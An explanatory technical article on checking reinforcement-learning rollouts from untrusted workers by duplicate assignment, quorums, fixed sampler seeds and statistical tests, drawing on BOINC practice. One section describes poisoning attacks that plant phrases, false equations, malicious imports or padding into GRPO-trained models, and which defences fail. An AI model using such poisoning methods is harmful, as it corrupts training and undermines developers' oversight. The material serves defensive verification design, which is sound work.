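# Checking reinforcement learning rollouts by assigning the same task to several workers

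## Rollout tasks handed to untrusted workers

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more probable. A rollout is a recorded attempt, with the text the model generated and its grade, called the reward. Producing rollouts can take several times more computing than learning from them, and some projects now pass that work to volunteers or paid strangers over the internet. A stranger's computer that generates rollouts is a worker, and the party that hands out tasks and accepts or rejects results is the coordinator. The coordinator has to decide whether the returned text really came from the model. One way is to give several workers the same task and compare their answers, as volunteer computing projects have long done.

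### Tokens, rewards and groups

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. If only three tokens are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the first rises to 87%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Many systems draw only from the k most probable tokens, which is called top-k sampling. The sampler seed is the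 number that determines the sequence of random draws.

Training needs this randomness because identical attempts would leave nothing to compare. The randomness also means two honest attempts at the same prompt soon diverge, because one different token changes the context for every token after it.

For mathematics and programming tasks, a short program usually assigns the reward. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the known answer or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. The program does not check the reasoning.

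Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns rewards into updates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call it the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an attempt will do. GRPO drops that model and samples a group of completions for the same prompt. The DeepSeek-AI Team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the score of completion i, called its advantage, as

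A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 3 of 12 completions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 1 of 12 is correct, its advantage is +3.32. Dividing by the standard deviation gives this extra weight to groups in which nearly all completions are correct or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If all 12 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

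The update then raises or lowers the probability of each token in a completion in proportion to that completion's advantage. Every token gets the same multiplier, whether it was essential to the reasoning or filler.

### Why generation can leave the data centre

A worker needs nothing from other workers while it generates, and it sends back little data. A rollout of 10,000 tokens, stored as 32-bit integers, takes 40 kilobytes. Workers receive far more than they send, because each update changes the model and they need the new weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of this transfer as about 16 gigabytes per worker per step for a model with 8 billion parameters. The transfer takes 1.3 seconds over a data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second and 128 seconds over an ordinary link of 1 gigabit per second. Generation took 45 seconds in the same comparison, so a worker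 on the slower link would spend most of its time waiting.

That obstacle has shrunk because the trainer can send only the weights that changed. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights by tiny amounts, and rounding to the 16-bit format that workers use erases most of these adjustments, so only about 1% of the weights differ from one step to the next. Ruan and colleagues cut the transfer 79-fold this way for an 8-billion-parameter model. Miahi and Belilovsky cut it more than 100-fold in a live deployment over the public internet, and their workers rebuilt the trainer's 16-bit weights bit for bit. Exact copies also help with checking, because two workers on the same task can start from the same model.

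The learning step can stay on trusted hardware while untrusted workers generate the rollouts. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, a live network that pays strangers for rollouts, uses a single central trainer and distributes only the generation, which Templar considers the bottleneck. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues measured more than four times as much computing for generation as for training.

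By the time a rollout arrives, the trainer has usually updated the weights that produced it. Small delays like this seem to do little damage. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to four steps old, and its rewards were similar to those of a run without delay. Templar Research came close to an undelayed baseline with rollouts up to eight steps old, though in a single run.

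### What a worker can fake, and who loses

A worker can depart from its instructions in at least six ways. In the table, the payer is whoever rewards workers for rollouts, and the learner is the model being trained. A quantized model stores its weights at lower precision, so it takes fewer resources to run.

| What the worker does | What the worker gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a smaller or quantized model | Cheaper generation | The payer; the learner too if the substitute differs much from the real model |
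| Uses old weights | No need to download new ones | Mainly the payer while the delay is a few steps; the learner beyond that |
| Invents text | No generation at all, or control over what the model learns | Both, and the learner badly if the text earns reward |
| Reports a false reward | Payment for failures | Both, unless the coordinator recomputes the reward |
| Submits only favourable attempts | Better-looking results, or control over what the model learns | Both |
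| Copies another worker | Payment for no work | Mainly the payer; the learner gets fewer independent attempts |

A false reward does the most harm where the model is weakest. If all twelve answers in a group are wrong, the model should learn nothing from them. But if a worker marks one as correct, that answer gets an advantage of +3.32, and the update pushes the model towards it. When a program computes the reward, the coordinator can easily correct the false reward by running the program again.

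Selective submission is harder to detect. A worker can keep generating until it has twelve correct answers and discard the failures. The right model generated every rollout in the group, but because they all earn the same reward, each has zero advantage and the payer has paid for rollouts that provide no training signal. A worker can also select correct answers for some other quality, which the learner will then pick up.

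Workers on paid networks have already found ways to cheat. Templar Research pays workers by the number of valid rollouts and at first checked only the model's internal values at sampled positions. Some workers generated the text with a smaller model, then ran the correct model once over the finished text to get the values the check required, which mostly just saved them money. Others inserted the answer by altering the first few tokens of a completion, so the learner received full reward for problems it hadn't solved. These completions became very short because no reasoning was needed after the answer.

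Bad rollouts can come from dishonest workers, but also from honest ones with a corrupted download or a failing graphics card, and the coordinator receives only the result.

### What poisoned rollouts did to honest models

Invented text can do serious damage even when nobody tampers with the rewards. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows this with an attack on GRPO, which applies the same multiplier to every token in a response. The attacker submits a correct solution with extra text in it. The response earns full reward, so training reinforces the extra text as strongly as the arithmetic.

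The researchers' test network had no central trainer. Four participants, one of them malicious, each trained their own copy of a small open model and shared completions with the rest. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the programming tests used the coding version of the same model. Each iteration covered 32 prompts with 12 completions apiece, and the researchers ran every attack five times for 100 iterations. For three of the attacks, the success rate is the share of the honest participants' own completions that show the planted behaviour. For the fourth, the researchers measured the length of those completions.

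| Attack | Planted behaviour | Result without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text injection | The phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning | Almost 100% within 40 iterations | Works | Works |
| False equation | 2 + 2 = 5, or 2 × 2 = 5 | About 90% | Fails | Attack succeeds until about iteration 50, then fades |
| Code injection | Importing a library that the attacker could own | Over 50% | Works | Works |
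| Padding | Correct but needlessly long answers | Length more than doubles | Fails | Fails |

The code attack scored lowest partly because the models often solved the problem without any of the functions in the attacker's library.

One malicious participant in four is a large share, and the attack weakens as that share shrinks. Suppose a fraction p of the completions in a group are poisoned and earn reward 1, while the rest earn 0. Each poisoned completion then has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), and their combined effect is p times that, or √(p(1−p)). This effect is strongest when half the group is poisoned, and at one fifth it still has 80% of its peak strength. Correct answers from honest participants weaken it further. When all participants contributed to the same groups, the text attack failed at very low malicious shares.

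Poisoning is a greater threat when each participant returns whole groups for its own prompts, because the attacker can fill half a group with poisoned solutions and the other half with gibberish to make the poison stand out as much as possible. In this arrangement, the false-equation attack lost little of its strength as the malicious share fell. Withholding the answer key does not stop such an attacker. When Blagoev and colleagues had the attacker generate several solutions and treat the most common answer as correct, the text and padding attacks worked about as well as they had with the key.

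The speed of these results probably overstates the danger to a large run. The experiments used a learning rate, which scales each update, of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ destabilized GRPO training in their tests, and smaller updates should slow the spread of a planted phrase. Most of the attacks also took longer to succeed on a model with 3 billion parameters. The weakness remains, though, because the same multiplier still applies to every token.

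The token check in the table is a form of re-scoring, which runs a submitted token sequence through the model in one pass to find what the model would have computed at each position. Honest participants sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens, so a token outside the top 50 shows that the text came from another source. The check takes little compute, but every participant must hold the same model. It missed the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =".

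The judge is a separate model with 14 billion parameters that reads each completion and sets the reward to zero if it finds something wrong or irrelevant. In a separate trial, it accepted under 2% of the false equations and under 4% of the injected phrases. It also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions, which is a lot for a filter on training data. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the good solutions but also accepted 37% of the injected phrases, often because it did not treat the phrase as irrelevant. The attackers in these experiments did not try to evade either defence, so attackers who adapted to the defences would presumably do better.

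The padding attack beat both defences. The attacker asked the current model for 80 completions per question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. Every token came from the right model and the answers were sound, so the only manipulation was in choosing which completions to submit. Inspecting one rollout cannot reveal the attempts that the worker threw away. Blagoev and colleagues describe a remedy but did not build it. If the sampler seed is public and the arithmetic is reproducible to the last bit, another machine can regenerate the completion and check whether it matches. Each prompt and seed would then have only one acceptable completion, so a worker could not generate several and choose among them.

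### Giving the same task to several workers

Under duplicate assignment, the coordinator gives the same task to several workers, and each worker's execution is called a replica. The coordinator accepts a result only when a set number of replicas, called the quorum, agree. Volunteer computing projects such as BOINC use the same method.

Checking rollouts by assigning the same task to several workers has three problems. Honest workers sample tokens at random, so their texts differ unless the coordinator fixes the sampler seed, and even with a fixed seed, different machines may still produce different texts. Each extra replica repeats the most compute-intensive part of training. Workers who collude can also return the same false rollout, so their results match.

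## How volunteer computing projects decide by quorum

Volunteer computing projects have used strangers' machines since the 1990s, and most now run on BOINC, open-source software that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002. Anderson, who led its development, counted about 700,000 participating devices in *BOINC* (2018). *SETI@home* (2025), a retrospective on the project that searched radio-telescope data for signals from other civilizations, attributes wrong results to overheating processors, bugs in particular versions of the program, and volunteers who hacked the software to get credit for work they hadn't done. BOINC's designers trust only the project's own servers and rely mainly on duplicating tasks to check everything else.

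### From task to accepted result

For a single task, the procedure is as follows:

1. The coordinator creates at least two replicas of the task and sets a deadline for each.
2. It sends the replicas to workers owned by different volunteers. Before sending one, it checks whether that volunteer has already received a replica of the same task.
3. Each worker runs the program and uploads the output.
4. When enough replicas have finished, a program called the validator compares their outputs.
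5. If a strict majority agree, the coordinator accepts one of the matching outputs as the result and grants credit to the workers that returned them.
6. If there is no majority, the coordinator sends another replica to another volunteer and compares again, until it finds a majority or reaches a limit.

The minimum quorum is the number of replicas that must finish before the comparison starts. Suppose a project sets it to 2 but creates 3 replicas at first. If the first two outputs agree, the coordinator accepts one of them and cancels the third replica if no worker has started it. If a worker is already running it, the coordinator keeps the accepted output and compares the late result with it, so that an honest but slow volunteer still gets credit. If the first two outputs disagree, the third can decide the result by matching one of them, because two out of three is a strict majority. The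 validator then marks the output that doesn't match as invalid, as BOINC's *Validators* explains. The third replica is often unnecessary, but it saves time when one of the others is slow or wrong.

The project also limits how many replicas may fail, for instance by crashing, and how many may finish without producing a majority. If the second limit is 6 and a seventh replica finishes with still no majority, the coordinator abandons the task. Anderson describes this limit as protection against programs whose output varies from run to run. A language model that samples its tokens freely would reach it on almost every task.

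Projects set their own quorums, deadlines and retry limits. Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars and gravitational waves, used a quorum of three in its first year and two after that. It typically gave volunteers two weeks to return a result, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). If a volunteer missed the deadline or the results disagreed, it sent another replica to another volunteer. MilkyWay@home, which fits models of our galaxy's outer stars, sent a calculation out until two volunteers agreed, and gave up after five attempts, according to *Fitting the density substructure of the stellar halo with MilkyWay@home* (2018). Some projects also skip most of this duplication for volunteers with a good record.

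Credit is BOINC's estimate of how much computing a volunteer has contributed. Volunteers compete for it, so some have a reason to cheat, and BOINC grants it only for results that pass validation. Because workers on the same task may claim different amounts, BOINC takes a weighted average that reduces the influence of outliers and grants that amount for each valid replica. A worker therefore gains little by inflating its claim. A network that pays for rollouts could likewise pay only for those that pass validation.

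### When correct results differ

Two honest workers can return different numbers for the same task because computers keep only a limited number of digits, and the last few vary between processors and mathematical libraries. BOINC offers four ways to handle these differences.

A project can remove the differences by choosing the compiler, its settings and the mathematical libraries so that every machine returns the same bits. The validator can then require an exact match. Anderson reports that McIntosh and colleagues showed this is possible for Fortran programs on the major platforms. According to BOINC's *Job replication*, however, it is difficult and generally makes the program slower. Even then, if the program saves its progress with fewer digits than it uses in memory, a worker that stops and resumes will return a different result from one that runs straight through.

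The second option is to accept results that differ by less than a set tolerance. SETI@home did this because small rounding differences built up in its signal calculations. Einstein@Home combined a tight comparison with a loose one, as Aasi, Abadie and colleagues (2012), in *Einstein@Home all-sky search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S5 data*, describe. Each worker returned a list of 10,000 candidate signals. The frequency, sky position and rate of frequency change had to agree to within floating-point accuracy, meaning the precision at which the computer stores such numbers. The validator then compared the significance scores x and y that the two workers gave, and accepted them if

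|x − y| / (x + y) < 0.12

A score of 10 would therefore match anything from about 7.9 to 12.7. Honest workers' scores differed by much less, with a standard deviation of only about 0.012 in this ratio. A worker could have lowered every score by a fifth and still matched an honest partner.

Comparing results within a tolerance works only if small differences stay small. If a simulation doubles an error at every step, a discrepancy of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 after 53 steps. Simulations of molecules are unstable in this way, and Anderson (2022), in *A brief history of BOINC*, notes that different computers can produce widely differing answers that are equally correct. A tolerance wide enough to accept all of them would also accept many wrong answers.

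Michela Taufer, who created the first BOINC project, found a way to check unstable simulations, which BOINC calls homogeneous redundancy. The coordinator sorts workers into numerical classes, within which all machines return bit-identical results for a program. The worker that receives the first replica determines the class, and the coordinator sends every further replica to a machine in that class. The validator can then require the results to match exactly.

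BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy* offers a coarse division of machines into about 15 classes, by operating system and processor family, and a fine one into about 80, which separates individual processor lines such as Celeron and Pentium. Some projects need far fewer classes. valterc (2014), the administrator of one such project, found in *Validation problems (update)* that correct results from Windows machines differed slightly from everyone else's and failed the exact comparison. The project kept that comparison by putting Windows machines in one class and all others in a second.

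This method fails if the classes are wrong. BOINC's list does not reflect current processors, so two machines in the same class may still return different bits. A project can find the right boundaries by starting with many classes and merging those whose results match, or by starting with few and splitting them where comparisons fail. Workers can also sit idle if every task in the coordinator's queue already belongs to a different class. To prevent this, BOINC can reserve places in the queue for each class, in proportion to its computing power.

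The fourth option is to fix the program version. A project may have one version for ordinary processors and another for graphics cards, and their results may both be valid but impossible to compare. Homogeneous redundancy doesn't separate these versions, so BOINC has another setting that makes every replica of a task use the same one. BOINC's *Homogeneous App Version* recommends this setting only when the project is sure that all versions are correct, because results from different versions are no longer checked against each other.

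Numerical classes weaken this cross-checking too. Suppose a program reads a variable that it never set. The variable is often zero on Linux but may hold a random value on Windows. Two Linux machines would then agree on a wrong answer, while a Linux machine and a Windows machine would probably disagree and reveal the bug.

### Why agreement is evidence

Agreement is evidence because two workers that go wrong independently will usually go wrong in different ways. Let e be the probability that a replica is wrong, and s the probability that two wrong results coincide. If errors are independent, the first two replicas are both wrong and still agree with probability

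e² s

Suppose e is 0.02, so a project that accepted single results would let through one wrong result in 50. The value of s might be 10⁻⁶ for a task with many possible wrong outputs, but it is 1 when only one wrong output is possible, as with a yes-or-no question.

The formula covers only the first pair of replicas. When those two disagree, the coordinator sends a third, which may return the same wrong result as one of them. Three replicas form three possible pairs, so the risk of accepting a wrong result roughly triples.

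| Chance that wrong results coincide | Wrong result accepted from the first pair | Wrong result accepted, counting a third replica |
|---|---|---|
| s = 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 2.5 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1 in 830 million |
| s = 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,500 | 1.2 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 845 |

Duplication makes a wrong result many times less likely to be accepted, even in the worst case. In the better case, most of the protection comes from s.

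Aasi and colleagues made the same calculation for a real search. About 0.015% of results failed when the validator compared them with their partners, probably because of rounding differences between machines. Squaring that rate, which assumes that s is 1, gives an upper limit of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of a false match per task. Over the search's roughly 11 million tasks, that is at most about 0.25 expected false matches. Aasi and colleagues concluded that even one was unlikely. At the limit, the chance of at least one would be about 22%, but s was surely far below 1, because two faulty lists of candidates would rarely contain the same frequencies and positions.

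The estimate's weaker assumption is that workers err independently. Aasi and colleagues measured e by counting disagreements, which misses errors that two workers share. If a bug gives every worker the same wrong answer on one task in 1,000, the project will accept those answers however many replicas it uses and however small s is for unrelated errors. Colluding workers can produce the same effect deliberately.

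A project has little control over e, which depends on other people's hardware and honesty, but it has more control over s because it decides what the workers must return.

### When the answer is easy to guess

Anderson gives primality checks as an example of a task where s is high. Almost none of the numbers tested in a search for very large primes are prime, so a worker can skip the calculation, return "not prime" every time and nearly always be right. Its answers then match those of honest partners, and it receives credit for them.

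Most of these guesses are correct and don't harm the search, but a guess is wrong when the number is prime. If 2% of workers always return "not prime", both replicas of a prime will go to such workers once in 2,500 cases, and the project will miss the discovery. Including cases where the first two replicas disagree and a third decides, it will miss about one prime in 845. The quorum protects the search fairly well but gives cheating workers credit for nearly every task. Matching answers are probably right, but they don't show that the workers did the calculation.

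The remedy is to make the program return extra output that depends on intermediate results. The Fermat test, a common check for primes, shows how this could work. To test a number m, the program picks a base a, raises it to the power m − 1 and finds the remainder r after division by m. When m does not divide a, r is 1 for every prime m, so any other remainder proves that m is not prime. With a = 2, the test shows that neither 15 nor 35 is prime, but the remainder is 4 for 15 and 9 for 35.

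For a number of record size, the practical way to find r is to do the whole long chain of squarings. Li and Gallot (2022), in *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme*, point out that a single error makes the rest of the chain incorrect. If each worker had to return the last 64 bits of r as well as the verdict, a made-up value would match an honest partner's about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, and two cheats who guessed separately would match each other no more often.

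A mathematical check can sometimes catch errors without a second replica. *Irregular primes to two billion* (2016) calculated a long list of numbers for each prime p and verified the whole list with one checksum. A random error would pass with probability 1/p, which was below 1 in 160 million for the primes being added. Even if the calculation had gone wrong for every one of those primes, the expected number of missed errors would have been only about 0.13. The check exposed a handful of machines with poor memory that failed several times a day. The researchers excluded any machine that failed even once and repeated all its work.

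Such a check is good at finding faulty hardware, but a cheat who knows the correct checksum can report it without doing the work. BOINC warns that volunteers may reverse-engineer a program to defeat its internal checks. Comparing extra output can stop cheating only if no one can predict that output without doing the work. The coordinator doesn't know the right value either, so it needs a second worker's output for comparison.

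The volunteer project PrimeGrid used to run every test twice, but it has found a way to avoid the second run. A worker can now save values at regular intervals during the chain of squarings and use them to build a short certificate. The checker combines the claims about all the intervals, using weights that the worker cannot choose, and tests them together with about as much computation as one interval takes. Forging a certificate would require solving a mathematical problem that the method's designers assume is hard. Li and Gallot report that the change immediately doubled PrimeGrid's throughput. The method relies on the algebra of repeated multiplication, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models.

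Workers can guess the rewards for rollouts, just as they can guess primality verdicts, but the text of a rollout is far harder to guess. If a model solves 95% of the problems in a set, a worker that always reports a reward of 1 will usually agree with an honest partner without running the model.

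## What it means for two rollouts to agree

A quorum works for most BOINC projects because every honest worker should return the same output, within a tolerance. A language model that samples its tokens can produce many correct outputs for the same prompt. A coordinator that compares replicas therefore needs a rule for how much of the randomness to fix and which part of the rollout must match.

### Task seeds and sampler seeds

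The task seed is the number that fixes which prompt or environment instance a worker receives. In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues used one to stop workers from picking easy problems. Each worker selected its prompts at random, starting from

seed = worker's address × training step + number of submissions so far in that step

The coordinator repeated the selection to check that the worker had used the right prompts. Because the selection formula includes the worker's address, different workers get different prompts. To create replicas, a coordinator would have to leave the address out.

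Two honest workers given the same task seed can still produce different text, because each samples its tokens independently. If there are three possible tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the workers pick the same one with probability 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 51%. Most tokens are more predictable than this, but rollouts are long. Even with a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, two workers would produce the same 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts.

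The sampler seed fixes the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The software lays these out as segments of a line from 0 to 1, draws a number, and picks the token whose segment contains it. A draw of 0.45 selects the third token, because its segment runs from 0.30 to 0.60. A second worker with the same probabilities and the same draw also selects the third token. Both workers append it, so they begin the next step with the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each step until the rollout ends. This reasoning fails if the workers compute slightly different probabilities, which can happen when their machines round numbers differently.

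Each completion in a GRPO group needs its own sampler seed, because completions that shared one would be identical. The coordinator can calculate each seed from the task number and the completion's position in the group, so that all replicas of the same completion use the same seed.

### Four levels of agreement

The coordinator can ask for a match at any of four levels.

| What must match | What a match shows | What it can miss | Honest workers it rejects |
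|---|---|---|---|
| Bits: the returned files are identical, including any recorded probabilities | Both workers did the same calculation, or one copied it | Collusion, copying and shared errors | Those in a different numerical class |
| Tokens: the text is identical | Both workers generated the same text, or one copied it | The same, plus a substitute model that happens to produce the right text | Those whose rounding changed a token |
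| Final answer or reward | Both rollouts had the same outcome | Guesses, planted text and selection among attempts | Those that failed where their partner succeeded, or the reverse |
| Distribution: many rollouts from one worker resemble many from the model | The worker probably used something close to the right model most of the time | A small share of false rollouts, and generators tuned to pass | A few by chance, and those with slightly different settings |

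Matching bits or tokens is practical only with a fixed sampler seed. For training, matching tokens is nearly as good as matching bits, because the trainer can recompute everything else from the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a rollout is effectively legitimate if an altered model returns exactly the right tokens. The buyer may still have paid for a more expensive model than the worker ran.

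Two workers that skip the work and return empty completions will match exactly, so even an exact-match check also needs a way to reject trivial outputs. Jaghouar and colleagues required each completion either to reach the length limit or to stop at an end marker to which the model assigned a probability above 0.1.

Comparing workers' rewards works worst on the problems most useful for training. If the model solves a problem with probability p, two honest workers get different rewards with probability 2p(1 − p). In a preliminary experiment, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards barely improved until they trained only on problems the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. At those rates, two honest workers would get different rewards between 22% and 50% of the time.

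Using a third replica to settle the disagreement would distort the training data. If the model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, a coordinator that accepts whichever reward two of the three replicas share would accept a correct answer only about once in 89 tasks. GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages, so this quorum would discard most of what the model could learn from the problem. Blagoev and colleagues similarly object to filtering out unusual rewards, because a model early in training needs its few successful completions to improve.

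### Guessed rewards and different reasoning

If the model solves 95% of the problems in a set, two honest workers report the same reward about 90% of the time. Two cheats that always report success agree every time, so a coordinator that ranked workers by agreement would rank the cheats above the honest workers.

Recomputing the reward exposes false reports but doesn't stop workers from guessing the answer. Two cheating workers are unlikely to guess the same large number independently, but on a true-or-false question they will match half the time if they guess at random, and every time if both always answer "true". As with the primality tests, the remedy is to compare output that workers can't predict, in this case the full text generated under a fixed sampler seed.

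Two honest workers can also reach the same correct answer by different reasoning. One may set up an equation while the other tries possible values. If the coordinator hasn't fixed the sampler seed, comparing their tokens would reject at least one good rollout. Comparing only their answers would accept both, but it would also accept a solution that has the same answer and a planted phrase or a false equation in the middle.

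A rollout's reward can be a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning, even when every worker is honest. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when a model guesses after an inconclusive chain of thought. The researchers collected rollouts from two models with about 30 billion parameters and kept the first 90% of each reasoning trace. They concluded that some short, correct rollouts consisted mostly of low-quality reasoning, and that a substantial fraction of the incorrect ones had been on the right path. Two replicas with a reward of 1 may therefore have little in common, and a replica with a reward of 0 may contain better reasoning than either.

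### Submitting the best of many attempts

Suppose the coordinator fixes the prompt but lets each worker make its own random draws, and the model solves the problem in 5 of 16 attempts on average. A worker that makes four attempts and submits a correct one if there is one will succeed 78% of the time. Re-scoring the submission won't expose this selection, and neither will comparing it with an honest worker's replica, because two honest workers' texts would also differ.

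When the sampler seed is fixed, a worker can't generate several completions and choose among them, because rerunning a completion gives the same text and text from another seed won't match an honest replica's. This is why the remedy Blagoev and colleagues suggested would stop the padding attack.

A worker also can't gain much by withholding results. When a worker doesn't return a completion, the coordinator gives the same task and seed to another worker, which generates the same text, so withholding only delays the result. If workers used their own random draws, the replacement would be a new attempt, and a worker could raise the average reward of the remaining completions by withholding its failed attempts.

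The protection works only if the worker cannot influence the seed. A worker that could choose the seed would try many and report the one with the best result. A seed formula that included the worker's address would have the same weakness if one person could register several addresses and use whichever gave the most favourable text.

### When a website, clock or tool changes

In an agent task, the model takes actions, such as searching a website or running a program, and reads the results before it continues. Suppose two workers run a customer-support agent with the same sampler seed. The first worker's agent looks up an order and finds the refund pending, but the second's looks it up an hour later and finds the refund paid. The models then read different text and compute different probabilities, so the rollouts diverge even though both workers are honest. Rollouts can also diverge if the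 agent reads the time from a clock.

Even with the same sampler seed, two rollouts can differ because a web page changes or a service times out. Hydari and Iqbal recommend running repeat tests against a saved copy of the environment or recorded tool results. Recording works well with a fixed sampler seed because honest replicas should make the same calls in the same order, so they can use the same recording. But the coordinator should supply the recording. If the first worker supplies it, that worker can invent a tool result, and an honest second worker will reproduce the false rollout.

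Environments can also be broken from the start. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), an account of training a coding agent, found that 6.9% of the instances in one task set were invalid, including 5.9% that failed a test of their starting state. The training system runs this test first. If the test fails, the system abandons the attempt as an environment fault so that it doesn't count against the model.

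Duplicate assignment also requires workers to report faults separately from genuine rewards of 0. If they report a fault as a reward of 0, a fault in one replica looks like a disagreement and a fault in both looks like a match. But a worker could falsely claim a fault to discard an unwanted rollout, so the coordinator should have another machine repeat the starting-state test.

For tasks that change existing software, the system in *Train What You Deploy* applies the agent's changes to a new copy of the environment and runs the tests there. A coordinator could do the same on its own hardware to check whether the submitted code works, but this wouldn't show how the worker produced it.

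Some live environments cannot be frozen. For these, Hydari and Iqbal suggest measuring success rates over many runs, and a coordinator can compare workers by the same measure.

### Comparing success rates

GRPO already generates several completions for each prompt. INTELLECT-2 used 16 completions for each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 per training step. If several workers contribute to every group, the coordinator can compare their success rates without extra generation. Blagoev and colleagues call this horizontal training, where each of m workers generates 1/m of the completions for the same prompts.

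*F-GRPO* (2026) describes a group as a set of independent attempts, each with the same probability of success for that prompt. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution. If the true pass rate is 5/16, the probability that an honest worker gets at least k successes in 16 attempts is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(16, x) × (5/16)^x × (11/16)^(16−x)

where x runs from k to 16 and C(16, x) is the number of ways to choose x attempts out of 16. The probability of 14 or more successes is about 5 in a million, so a worker that returns 14 has almost certainly cheated. Ten or more has a probability of about 1%. But 7 or more has a probability of about 21%, so a worker that turns 5 successes into 7 is safe if the coordinator looks at only one group.

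Pooling many prompts exposes this worker because its extra successes grow in proportion to the number of prompts, while the standard deviation of the success count grows only with the square root of that number. The table uses assumed pass rates of 5/16 on every prompt without the cheat and 7/16 with it.

| Prompts | Completions | Expected from an honest worker | Expected from the cheat | Standard deviation for an honest worker | Chance that an honest worker reaches the cheat's total |
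|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 7 | 1.9 | 21% |
| 10 | 160 | 50 | 70 | 5.9 | 0.06% |
| 256 | 4,096 | 1,280 | 1,792 | 30 | Practically zero |

Real prompts differ in difficulty, but the coordinator can still add them up. If a worker makes n attempts at each prompt and succeeds x(i) times on prompt i, whose pass rate is p(i), the worker's excess in standard deviations is

z = Σ (x(i) − n p(i)) / √(Σ n p(i)(1 − p(i)))

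The coordinator rarely knows the pass rates and has to estimate them from other workers, whose results also vary by chance. If it compares two workers with equal numbers of attempts, it needs about twice as many prompts to reach the same confidence as it would if it knew the pass rates. The workers must also use the same version of the model, since its pass rates change during training. The comparison works only if most of the other workers are honest, because otherwise an honest worker's results will be the ones that differ.

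Small amounts of cheating can go undetected even in a large pool of completions. With 4,096 completions at a pass rate of 5/16, a threshold of three standard deviations is about 89 successes, or 2.2 percentage points. A worker that inflates its rate by one point will usually stay below that threshold. An honest worker will exceed it by chance about once in 740 batches, so a coordinator with hundreds of workers should wait for repeated evidence before it punishes anyone.

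Payment rules may encourage modest cheating. Jaghouar and colleagues discarded groups in which every completion received the same reward. If a network paid only for the remaining groups, a worker would gain nothing by returning 16 successes out of 16. It could earn more by adding one fake success to a group that would otherwise have none, which is much harder to notice than a group of 16 successes.

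Comparing success rates also doesn't detect selection that leaves the number of successes unchanged. A worker could return the normal mix of successes and failures but choose the longest rollouts of each kind. The coordinator could compare lengths too, but the worker could then select for some other property.

### Comparing distributions of text

Statistical tests can compare the text itself and don't need a shared sampler seed. Researchers developed these tests for customers who pay for access to a particular model and want to check that the provider is running it. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a difference when there is none.

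Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect completions of the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two completions by counting the positions at which the tokens match, and then calculate

D = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

D is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy. If both samples come from the same model, a completion from A should resemble those from B as much as it resembles others from A, so D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the completions between the two samples and recalculate D.

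With 25 prompts and about 10 completions per prompt, the test detected quantized models and models with a hidden watermark with a median power of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

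A simpler test that counts only identical completions will eventually detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no duplicates. Comparing pass rates is also simpler, but it can miss differences however large the sample is, because two models can solve the same share of problems in different ways.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) need only one completion per prompt from the provider. They generate 100 more with a trusted copy of the model and score all 101. A completion's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, with rank 1 for the token the trusted model gave the highest probability. They then find where the provider's score falls among the other 100. If the provider runs the right model, every position from lowest to highest is equally likely. Over 100 prompts, the positions should then spread out evenly,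 and a standard test measures how far they depart from this.

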